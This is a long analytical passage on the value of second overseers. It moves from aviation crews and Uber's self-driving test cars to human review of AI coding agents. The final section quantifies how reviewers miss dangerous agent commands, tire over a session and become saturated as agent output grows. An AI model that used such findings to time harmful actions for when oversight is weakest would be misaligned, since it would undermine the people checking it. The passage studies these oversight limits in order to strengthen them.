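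Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor flying as a passenger, offered to help and entered the cockpit about 13 minutes after the failure. The captain, Al Haynes, first sent him back to the cabin to look at the wings, and Fitch reported that the main control surfaces were not moving. Haynes then told him to operate the throttles, which freed Haynes and the first officer to work the flight controls. The aircraft reached Sioux City about half an hour later and broke up on landing. According to the NTSB (1990), 111 of the 296 people on board died.

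In the last 20 seconds, Haynes called for less power. Fitch objected that closing the throttles would take away their only means of steering, according to the cockpit transcript reported in Deseret News' *Pilots disagreed seconds before crash, tape shows*. Fitch was a guest in another captain's cockpit, but he knew the aircraft well and had been steering it for some time. He could say what a power cut would do without claiming authority over the whole flight.

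Nobody can say how many people would have survived without Fitch. The crew had already discovered how to steer with the engines, so he contributed by doing it continuously while the others did their own jobs.

The role of the extra pilot on Lion Air flight 043 is less certain. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor made an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX push the nose down repeatedly. The crew landed safely in Jakarta. The next day, the same aircraft suffered the same failures with a different crew and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

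The headline of Swaragita (2019), *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight*, credits an extra pilot with the rescue. The quoted statement from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, confirms only that another pilot qualified on the 737 MAX 8 was in the cockpit from Denpasar to Jakarta, and that the investigators had interviewed him. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, two switches that disable the automatic trim prevented a disaster that night, but this does not establish who thought of using them.

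Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one crew had coped and the next had not. The presence of a third pilot on the first flight is one plausible explanation. But the two crews also differed in other ways, and comparing two flights cannot separate the third pilot's effect from the effects of those differences.

### What the extra pilots could add

| Flight | Extra pilot's job | Did the crew know something was wrong? | Time available |
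|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish 1951 | Observing a training flight | Not until the warning | About 2 minutes |
| Asiana 214 | Observing a training flight | Only late in the approach | Less than a minute once low on the approach |
| United 232 | Inspecting the wings, then working the throttles | Yes | About 30 minutes after he arrived |
| Lion Air 043 | Unclear | Yes | Probably 10 minutes or more |

The Lion Air figure is an estimate based on the next day's flight, which its pilots kept under control for about ten minutes.

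In both emergencies, the crew already knew they had a serious problem and needed help understanding or handling it. On the two approaches, someone first had to notice that something was wrong. An observer sees the same instruments as the pilots and may share their belief that the automation is controlling the speed. With no controls to operate, the observer can pay more attention to the instruments but may still not look at the right one.

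A specific task would have helped with that. For example, an airline could ask the observer to call out the speed at set heights, which is more useful than asking for general vigilance. Fitch had a task nobody else was doing, and he could see its effects immediately. Haynes had given him the authority to do it.

A fresh view seems to matter less. Fitch came from the cabin, but the extra pilot on the Lion Air flight had been in the cockpit throughout. The experts who joined the crew of the Manawanui also arrived after the problem began, but they worked on the same wrong diagnosis as everyone else. They had far less time than Fitch, which may explain some of the difference.

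Both crashes happened on training flights, when the instructor had to watch the trainee as well as the aircraft. Airlines may therefore assign observers to flights that are already riskier than usual, so crashes with three pilots aboard do not show that the third pilot made things worse. These four flights are also famous because of how they ended, so although they can suggest what makes an extra pilot useful, routine flights are better evidence of how often pilots catch each other's mistakes.

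### Sixty ordinary flights

For the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Ben Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines from the jump seat. He noted every deviation he saw from the company's procedures, however small, and recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight.

| Type of deviation | Number observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Flying and operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
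| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

The other pilot caught 63 percent of the deviations that someone corrected. The pilot who had made the mistake and outsiders such as air traffic controllers caught the rest of those. The other pilot therefore caught only about 11 percent of all deviations.

These figures do not measure how often a second pilot misses a dangerous error, because many of the deviations were trivial and Berman could not tell whether a pilot had missed one or had noticed it and let it pass. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1 percent of the occasions when they could have. On the 31 flights for which they traced what followed, 89 percent of deviations had no visible effect, and about 9 percent left the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed.

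Other researchers found higher rates of correction. In one study of airline flights the rate was 36 percent, and in another study, crews in a simulator detected and managed 63 percent of errors. The rate observed from the jump seat was probably lower because Berman tried to include even minor deviations.

Berman was in effect a third pilot on all these flights, and he saw hundreds of deviations that nobody corrected. Unlike the observers on the two crashed flights, he had a specific task, had studied each airline's manual beforehand and was taking notes. He judged only a few problems serious enough to speak up about. His record suggests that a person asked to look for particular deviations can see many, although the pilots may have seen some of them too.

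The most common monitoring deviation was a missed or late call of "one thousand feet to go", which a pilot makes as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. Crews missed the call or made it late about a third of the time, often because they waited for an automatic chime that sounds at almost the same moment. The call is supposed to be a check that does not depend on the automatic system. A pilot who waits for the chime no longer provides that check, and will miss the altitude if somebody has set the system wrongly and no chime sounds.

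Repeated checks by the same people can also fail together, so they may give much less protection than their number suggests. In August 2005, someone left the pressurisation of a Helios Airways 737 in its manual setting. Dismukes and Berman describe how the two pilots missed this during their preparations and again on two checklists. The pilots then mistook the warning for a different one and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed. All 121 people on board died.

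### Captains correct more than first officers

When first officers were flying, captains pointed out 27.9 percent of their deviations. When captains were flying, first officers pointed out only 12.1 percent. Both groups made similar numbers of deviations, so the difference was not simply due to captains making fewer.

First officers may notice fewer errors or challenge fewer of those they notice, and an observer in the jump seat cannot tell which. Simulator studies cited by Dismukes and Berman suggest that rank affects speaking up. Captains tended to correct errors with commands, whereas first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. When researchers asked why they had stayed silent, pilots of both ranks most often said they had seen the error but thought it too minor to mention.

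Letting a harmless slip pass without comment may often be sensible. A first officer who comments on every one can create a tense cockpit, and a captain who does so can discourage the first officer from speaking at all. But pilots cannot always tell at the time which slips are harmless.

Familiarity seemed to help crews, who made an average of 18.6 deviations per flight on their first day together and 13.9 on later days. The gap may reflect better coordination, more comfort with challenging each other, or both. Pairing strangers to keep their judgements independent could therefore lead to more deviations.

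### Limits agreed in advance

Airlines set stabilised-approach limits for landings, so the intervention threshold isn't left to each pilot's judgement. An aircraft must meet these limits by a set height, usually 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. By then it should be on the right path, with its wheels and flaps set for landing and its engines at suitable power. Typically, its speed must also be no more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed, and its descent no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. If the aircraft is outside the limits, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

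Crews rarely go around from an unstable approach. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) put unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 percent of all approaches and found that crews went around on only about 3 percent of those. Of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and crews continue about 388 of them to a landing. Berman saw the same pattern on a smaller scale. Nine of his 60 flights were still unstable at the final height limit, and eight of those landed.

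Most such landings end safely, and going around has risks too. Pilots told the researchers that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. The low compliance rate therefore does not show that 97 percent of these decisions were wrong.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. They multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65 percent) by the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have prevented (83 percent). This assumes that go-arounds would prevent other approach and landing accidents at the same rate, and it leaves out any accidents that the additional go-arounds would cause.

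### Why pilots land anyway

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots. Those who had experienced both an unstable landing and a go-around were randomly assigned to recall one or the other. Pilots recalling a go-around rated the instability as riskier (4.2 on a six-point scale) than those recalling a landing (2.4). Pilots who had landed said their own experience influenced the decision most. Fewer than half said the crew had discussed going around.

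They also reported more pressure from colleagues to land, less support for a go-around and more discomfort about challenging others. Yet the two groups scored almost the same on general willingness to challenge a colleague. As in the bystander and monitoring experiments, people's stated attitudes may be poor predictors of what they do.

Fear of punishment for going around does not seem to explain much, since only 3 to 7 percent of pilots said their company reprimanded people for it. But fewer than half of those who had landed said their company reprimanded people for continuing an unstable approach. Pilots also thought they could safely correct their speed and rate of descent as low as 500 feet, which is below the limit in cloud.

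The survey is limited evidence of what causes a go-around. Random assignment determined which event pilots recalled, but not the conditions they had faced. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway, so some of those approaches were probably more dangerous. The events had also happened about three years earlier on average, so pilots may have remembered them in a way that justified their decision.

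Managers did little to correct the pattern. In a second survey, only 27 percent of 128 airline managers estimated how often crews across the industry complied. Their average guess was 20 percent, about seven times the real figure. A pilot who lands safely from an unstable approach and hears nothing about it has good reason to conclude the limit is too strict. A few airlines reported compliance close to 100 percent, so the low rate is not inevitable.

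### Saying a number to a captain

A limit agreed beforehand should make it easier to speak up. The first officer can say "twenty knots fast", which reports an instrument reading, instead of "this doesn't look safe", which questions the captain's judgement. Blajev and Curtis argue that stating a fact reduces the effect of a large difference in rank. The captain has also accepted the limit at a time when nobody was under pressure to land. Because the procedure assigns the call to the pilot monitoring, neither pilot has to wonder who should make it.

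Some callouts are conditional, so the pilot monitoring speaks only if something is wrong. Silence may mean that the approach is stable, that the pilot has not looked, or that the pilot has noticed a problem but is afraid to speak up. Blajev and Curtis prefer calls that a pilot must make on every approach, because a missing call then shows that something is wrong with the monitoring. They also favour repeating a warning for as long as the problem lasts.

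These arguments are reasonable but largely untested. The survey did not compare first officers who stated numbers with those who gave opinions. Berman never heard a pilot state the size of a deviation on an unstable approach, though none of the airlines required pilots to do so.

Numbers also help only if a pilot reads them. The Turkish and Asiana crews had instruments that showed their falling speed, and Asiana required a stable approach by 500 feet. Even when the pilot monitoring makes a correct call, the pilot flying may answer "correcting" and expect to be within limits a few seconds later, and the pilot monitoring may agree. Dismukes and Berman note that five of the eight unstable approaches that continued had become stable by 500 feet, which makes it harder to insist on a limit at 1,000 feet.

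Many airlines also use the two-challenge rule. If the pilot flying does not respond adequately to two challenges, the other pilot assumes incapacitation and takes over, usually by saying "I have control". The rule permits a first officer to overrule a captain and specifies when to do so. It works best when the captain does not answer at all. If the captain replies but does too little, the first officer has to judge whether the response was adequate, which is the kind of judgement a fixed limit was meant to avoid.

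The rule also takes time. An airliner descending at 750 feet a minute covers the last 500 feet in 40 seconds and the last 100 feet in eight. If the pilot monitoring waits five seconds for a response to each of two challenges, the aircraft drops about 125 feet before the takeover begins. That leaves ample time at 500 feet but not enough at 100, where the pilot monitoring would have to call for a go-around or take control immediately.

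### Crew resource management

Airlines teach these habits through crew resource management, the training that shipping later adapted for the bridge. Crews learn to communicate, divide up work, challenge each other's decisions and accept being challenged. People often cite United 232 as a success for this approach because Haynes accepted help and gave Fitch a clear job, though we can't know how the same crew would have performed without the training.

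Most airlines were already teaching crew resource management, yet Berman, observing from the jump seat, recorded 56 cases of poor coordination between the pilots and 57 of poor planning for contingencies. Dismukes and Berman feared that the training had become a formality as airlines cut costs. They also pointed out that courses taught pilots to prioritise and share tasks but not how to divide their attention between several tasks at once.

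This shows that the training does not solve the problem, but it may still help. There was no comparable group of untrained crews, who might have corrected fewer than 18 percent of deviations. Dismukes and Berman recommend more specific training in how to challenge, detailed feedback on monitoring, and mentoring for new first officers. Some pilots had already found simple techniques. One captain asked his first officer, "Are you watching me?" before setting the switches for departure.

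## What happens when the number of overseers is cut

Organisations also remove overseers, usually because the automation has improved or because people are expensive. These cuts are the nearest thing outside the laboratory to a test of what a second overseer contributes, although other things tend to change at the same time. In late 2017, Uber reduced the number of people in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one. About five months later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit for part of a flight, and European regulators commissioned research on the idea before deciding whether to allow it.

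### From two operators to one

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how two operators divided the work in Uber's test cars. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The other, the "event tagger", sat alongside, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that reduced most note-taking to one or two touches, and gave both jobs to the driver. This allowed the company to run more test cars.

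The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as a tagger and switched to working alone in October 2017. By the following March, she had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show she had not touched it.

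| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving itself at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, with the pedestrian in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2 | Can still stop in time, but only with full braking from now | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back its response for one second | Looking down |
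| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber had also removed or weakened the automatic defences. Its engineers delayed emergency braking by a second so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms and the operator could take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

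Each of Uber's cars had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber also encouraged operators to report each other, but it weakened that system when it removed the second operator from the car, who was best placed to see a colleague using a phone.

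### Would a second operator have prevented the death?

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of safety and gave the remaining operator more to do. In its view, a second operator could have spotted the hazard and reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

The reminder would probably have helped more than a warning about the pedestrian. If a colleague had first noticed her as the car left the bend, the colleague would have had to recognise the danger and shout, and the operator would have had to look up and brake fully, all within 1.9 seconds. That might have been too late to avoid hitting her, though each second of full braking would have cut the car's speed by about 20 mph. But a colleague would have had most of a 39-minute drive to object to the phone, which the operator had put in place before the drive began. A colleague is probably better at deterring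 a deliberate choice like that than at stopping someone's mind from wandering.

But the crash does not prove that a second operator would have saved the pedestrian. If two people each look away 34 percent of the time, independently of each other, both will be looking away about 12 percent of the time. The tagger's job also involved looking at a screen. A driver with a colleague might look away more often, just as people in the plant-monitoring experiments checked less when they had a partner. A tolerant colleague might also say nothing about the phone. Uber caught the 18 phone users over a period that included several months with two operators in each car, and the figures do not show how many of the 18 had been working alone.

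Crash statistics are weak evidence about the effect of removing the second operator. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. It doesn't break the list down by number of operators or distance driven, and deaths are so rare that even a good comparison would need far more driving. The NTSB was also cautious about blaming the removal of the second operator, which it includes in its findings but not in its statement of probable cause. There it cites the operator's failure to monitor, along with Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

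Uber resumed road testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, and the person in the passenger seat was now explicitly required to watch the road as a backup. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and stopped delaying its own. Because Uber made these changes together, even a perfect record afterwards could not have shown how much the second person contributed.

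### Flying the cruise with one pilot

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. Manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot fly the aircraft during the cruise while the other sleeps, with both at the controls for take-off and landing. This arrangement, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations, could reduce the number of pilots a long-haul flight has to carry. A possible later step, single-pilot operations, would leave one pilot in charge from take-off to landing.

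Airline pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls. One may take a controlled rest, a nap of up to 45 minutes, while the other flies, and either may leave to use the toilet. The new arrangement would extend these periods to between two and two and a half hours.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether one pilot at the controls could be as safe as two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than finding that the arrangement is dangerous. Manufacturers gave the researchers few details when asked about the systems that would support a lone pilot, so for many of the risks the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work.

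Part of the evidence comes from a simulator experiment described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025). Airline crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario, a passenger became steadily more ill. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The captain was always the one resting, because the researchers did not want captains to make decisions without involving the other pilot. When the pilot at the controls called for help, the captain returned about two minutes later but was not allowed to act or join in decisions for another 15 minutes. This delay imitated recovery from sleep, though the captains had actually been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar. The researchers warned that there were too few crews for statistics, so the experiment can reveal problems but not show how common they are.

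One pilot, dealing alone with the sick passenger, chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the captain came back and they worked through the decision together. We can't tell from a single case how often lone pilots make such mistakes, but it shows that one can go uncorrected until the other pilot returns. If both pilots had been in their seats, the second could have questioned the choice immediately.

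### Who notices when the only pilot is ill?

In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, a pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated. The pilot's colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. The researchers proposed this as the standard for any replacement.

They found no device that could detect every kind of incapacity. Cameras can track blinking and drooping eyelids, but it is doubtful that they work reliably in all light or when a pilot wears sunglasses. Pilots would probably find sensors attached to the body too intrusive. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time during a quiet cruise, so a lack of inputs is weak evidence of incapacity. A colleague can also notice sweating or a change in skin colour, ask a question and listen to the answer.

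If cabin crew checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, they would find an unconscious pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as the colleagues in the simulation took. They might not recognise confusion at all, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

An incident on a Lufthansa flight gives some support to both sides. Dubois, in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*, describes how an aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes while the pilot was incapacitated and alone at the controls. The automation held it steady, as manufacturers would expect. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed within a few minutes, whereas one asleep in a rest area might not have appeared for two hours unless an alarm woke them.

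Drowsiness is a more common problem than sudden illness. In a second simulator experiment, also with a small number of crews, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots at the controls also reported boredom throughout. A colleague gives a tired pilot someone to talk to, just as a second person on a ship's bridge at night can keep the officer awake.

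A pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in throughout in case of turbulence, but healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average. If the pilot cannot wait, the only other pilot would have to take over and may have just woken up.

### Waking the second pilot

The case for flying with one pilot depends on how quickly the other can return to the controls after sleeping. People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Earlier research reviewed by Rutten and colleagues suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. Under current guidance on controlled rest, pilots already wait 20 minutes after a nap before returning to the controls.

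The crew of United 232 had roughly 43 minutes between the engine failure and the landing. A resting pilot who woke at the failure and waited 35 minutes before helping would have had less than ten minutes left. A sudden loss of cabin pressure allows much less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen, and in that time a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

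Pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to follow the 15-minute rule. Several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, particularly when the captain was the one waiting. That is understandable, since the captain remains responsible for the flight and can see a colleague struggling. But letting people decide when they are ready is risky too, because they tend to underestimate how much sleep inertia still affects them.

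The second experiment did not find that sleep inertia made crews perform worse. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after one pilot had been resting as they did in normal flight. But by the time the fire started, the resting pilot was awake and back in the cockpit, though for less than three minutes. The harder case, a fire that starts while one pilot is asleep, remained untested.

A pilot who has just been woken may also not know what is going on. After cutting one pilot's rest short, crews said they found it hard to work as a team again, partly because that pilot had missed so much. The researchers recommended systems that summarise what has changed, followed by a briefing once the most urgent actions are done. But giving a briefing adds work for a pilot who called for help because they already had too much to do.

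The timing of the call therefore matters. In routine cruise, the lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower, but for some it became high when the hydraulics failed. Those who expected the sick passenger to become a bigger problem and called early had less to cope with than those who called late. The final report does not give detailed criteria for when to call, because much depends on the flight and the pilot's condition. A pilot deciding alone may hesitate to wake a tired colleague for what could be a false alarm. Limits agreed before the rest period, like those for a stabilised approach, could make the decision easier.

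### The arguments over a second pilot

Manufacturers argue that the cockpit is already highly automated and that the cruise is a quiet part of the flight. They say one pilot could manage it safely with better systems, new procedures and training. The lone pilot would keep the autopilot on and wake the other if anything serious failed, and monitoring equipment would raise the alarm if the lone pilot became ill. The aircraft could also automatically avoid other traffic and descend after losing cabin pressure. Both pilots would have more time to sleep before landing, although nobody has shown that they would arrive better rested.

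The European Cockpit Association, a group of pilots' unions, objects that the plan removes highly qualified safety professionals from the flight deck. It believes the real purpose is to extend the limits on how long crews may fly, and that the industry sees a single pilot for the entire flight as the next step. Pilots have jobs at stake and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but some of the study's findings support the unions' safety argument. The researchers found no existing technology or procedure that fully replaces a second pilot's cross-checks. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has followed each step after an engine failure, but it is much less able to assess whether the pilot has chosen a sensible airport.

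The two sides also disagree about how much money airlines would save. Rutten and colleagues expected little saving, but they assumed that the legal limits on flying time would stay the same. If regulators relaxed those limits, as the unions fear, airlines could save more, which would give them a stronger reason to use the arrangement on the longest flights, where fatigue is likely to be greatest.

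EASA accepted the study's conclusion and said that today's cockpits would have to change before it considered such operations further. Its 2025 safety plan concentrates on introducing the new technology in cockpits that still have two pilots. This should produce better evidence than another small simulator study. If a monitoring system runs for years alongside a second pilot, regulators can compare how quickly each detects that the other pilot is drowsy and count the system's false alarms, without having to depend on it.

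AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) describes the decision as a temporary pause that followed strong union opposition, and predicts that Airbus will continue its research. EASA attributes the decision to the study's results. Flying with one pilot from take-off to landing, with no second pilot to wake, is further away. The consortium did only preliminary work to identify its risks.

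### One person for several ships or cars

A control centre for remotely supervised ships or driverless taxis can cut staffing further by giving each operator several vehicles. How many vehicles one operator can handle depends on how often they need help, how long each problem takes to resolve and what a vehicle can safely do while it waits.

Suppose each vehicle needs an operator's full attention 2 percent of the time, and problems arise independently. The table shows how often an operator would face a second problem at the same time.

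| Vehicles per operator | Share of the operator's time taken up by problems | Chance, when one vehicle needs help, that another does too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 20% | 17% |
| 20 | 40% | 32% |

An operator with ten vehicles would be free 80 percent of the time, which may look inefficient to a manager, but about one call in six would compete with another for the operator's attention. The real share of competing calls would be higher, because these calculations leave out the backlog that builds up while vehicles wait.

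If two operators look after 20 vehicles together and whoever is free takes the next call, only about 5 percent of calls will come when no one is free to take them, compared with 17 percent if each operator has ten vehicles of their own. But a shared queue allows each operator to leave a call to the other, so the centre should have software assign each call to a named person, as Meta did with code reviews.

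However, problems are often not independent. Fog in a harbour or a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights could leave many vehicles needing help at once. A centre staffed for an average day would then have too few operators.

An operator who turns from one vehicle to another also has to work out where it is, what is around it and what task it was carrying out. This should take less time than recovering from sleep, so the 35-minute figure for pilots does not apply, but the operator has missed just as much of what happened earlier. A vehicle should therefore hand over control only if it can stay safe long enough for the operator to understand the situation and act. Uber's car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded its alert a second later, too late for any remote operator to act. A taxi can often stop and wait, and a ship with open water around it can slow down.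 An airliner has to keep flying, so its automation would have to control it safely for much longer before a person who had been doing something else could take over.

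## Reviewing AI agents that act faster than people

An AI agent that manages a company's software or files can complete a harmful step within a second or two. A person watching live can prevent the harm only if they notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. People who oversee AI agents often have much less time than the officers on the Manawanui, who had about three minutes between the first failed turn and hitting the reef.

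Suppose a command deletes a folder two seconds after it appears on the screen, and a watcher needs at least five seconds to read it, recognise the mistake and press stop. Ten watchers could not save the folder any more than one could. Even if each had a 1 percent chance of reacting in time, ten people reacting independently would all be too slow about 90 percent of the time.

A second person becomes useful again if the software waits for approval before running an agent's proposed action, such as a deletion. The reviewer then has as long as the work can wait. This slows the agent down, even if a reviewer is always free. An agent that stops for 30 seconds 20 times an hour spends ten minutes of every hour waiting. Watching an agent live still makes sense when harm builds up slowly, for example when it spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program.

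### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, and each takes 20 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a live database or emailing a customer. That makes 1,000 actions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

| Who reviews what | Reviews per hour | Time per review | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person checks every action | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8.3 |
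| Two people check every action | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 16.7 |
| One person checks 5% of actions | 50 | 3 minutes | 2.5 |
| Two people check 5% of actions | 100 | 3 minutes | 5.0 |

These figures are minimums because they assume reviewers never take a break and actions arrive evenly. If reviewers spend 80 percent of their time reviewing, assigning one person to every action requires 10.4 reviewers, and assigning one person to 5 percent of actions requires 3.1. Having two people spend three minutes each on a small share of the actions requires fewer staff than having one person glance at every action.

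The saving from reviewing only 5 percent of actions is worthwhile only if they include most of the harmful ones. If the selection includes 80 percent of harmful actions and a reviewer catches 70 percent of those, the organisation stops 56 percent of all harmful actions. A reviewer who glanced at every action and caught half of the harmful ones would do nearly as well. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though its experiment did not test how well the reviewers performed.

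An organisation can have too few reviewers without realising it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation" as agents acting faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. Reviewers keep approving the agents' actions, and everything looks normal until a serious error gets through.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For a long time, it asked by default for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

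A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. To find out whether people were checking the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

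Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Adding reviewers would be a slow way to fix this. If each reviewer independently had the same 13.6 percent chance of refusing a dangerous command, two would stop 25 percent of them, and it would take about 15 to match the automated check.

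In the published counts, testers added little to the automated check. The check let 116 commands through, and testers refused six of them. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the machine's, so people and machine tended to miss the same commands. Combining them would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. This estimate is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

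The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic published it to support its decision to make the automated check the default for many of its customers. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a live system. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Its data from real use also favor the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. These data are harder to interpret than the experiment because users chose which to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

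People reject plans more readily than individual permission requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they are easier to judge because they show where the individual steps lead. The figure shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot dangerous ones, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

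Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder, reporting on a February 2026 Anthropic study, says new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions, according to Anthropic's text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual.

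This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, but it doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely. If they give the agent longer tasks, they have more time to interrupt each turn. Doubling the length of turns would nearly double the share of turns interrupted, even if users interrupted at the same rate per minute. The move away from approving each step also partly reflects people changing a default setting they found inconvenient. And like all live monitoring, interrupting can stop a long mistake but not one that takes two seconds.

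### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

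Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The amount of code merged without human review grew more than the percentages show. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

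The company's usual measures showed little of this. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell slightly, from 91 to 85 percent. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

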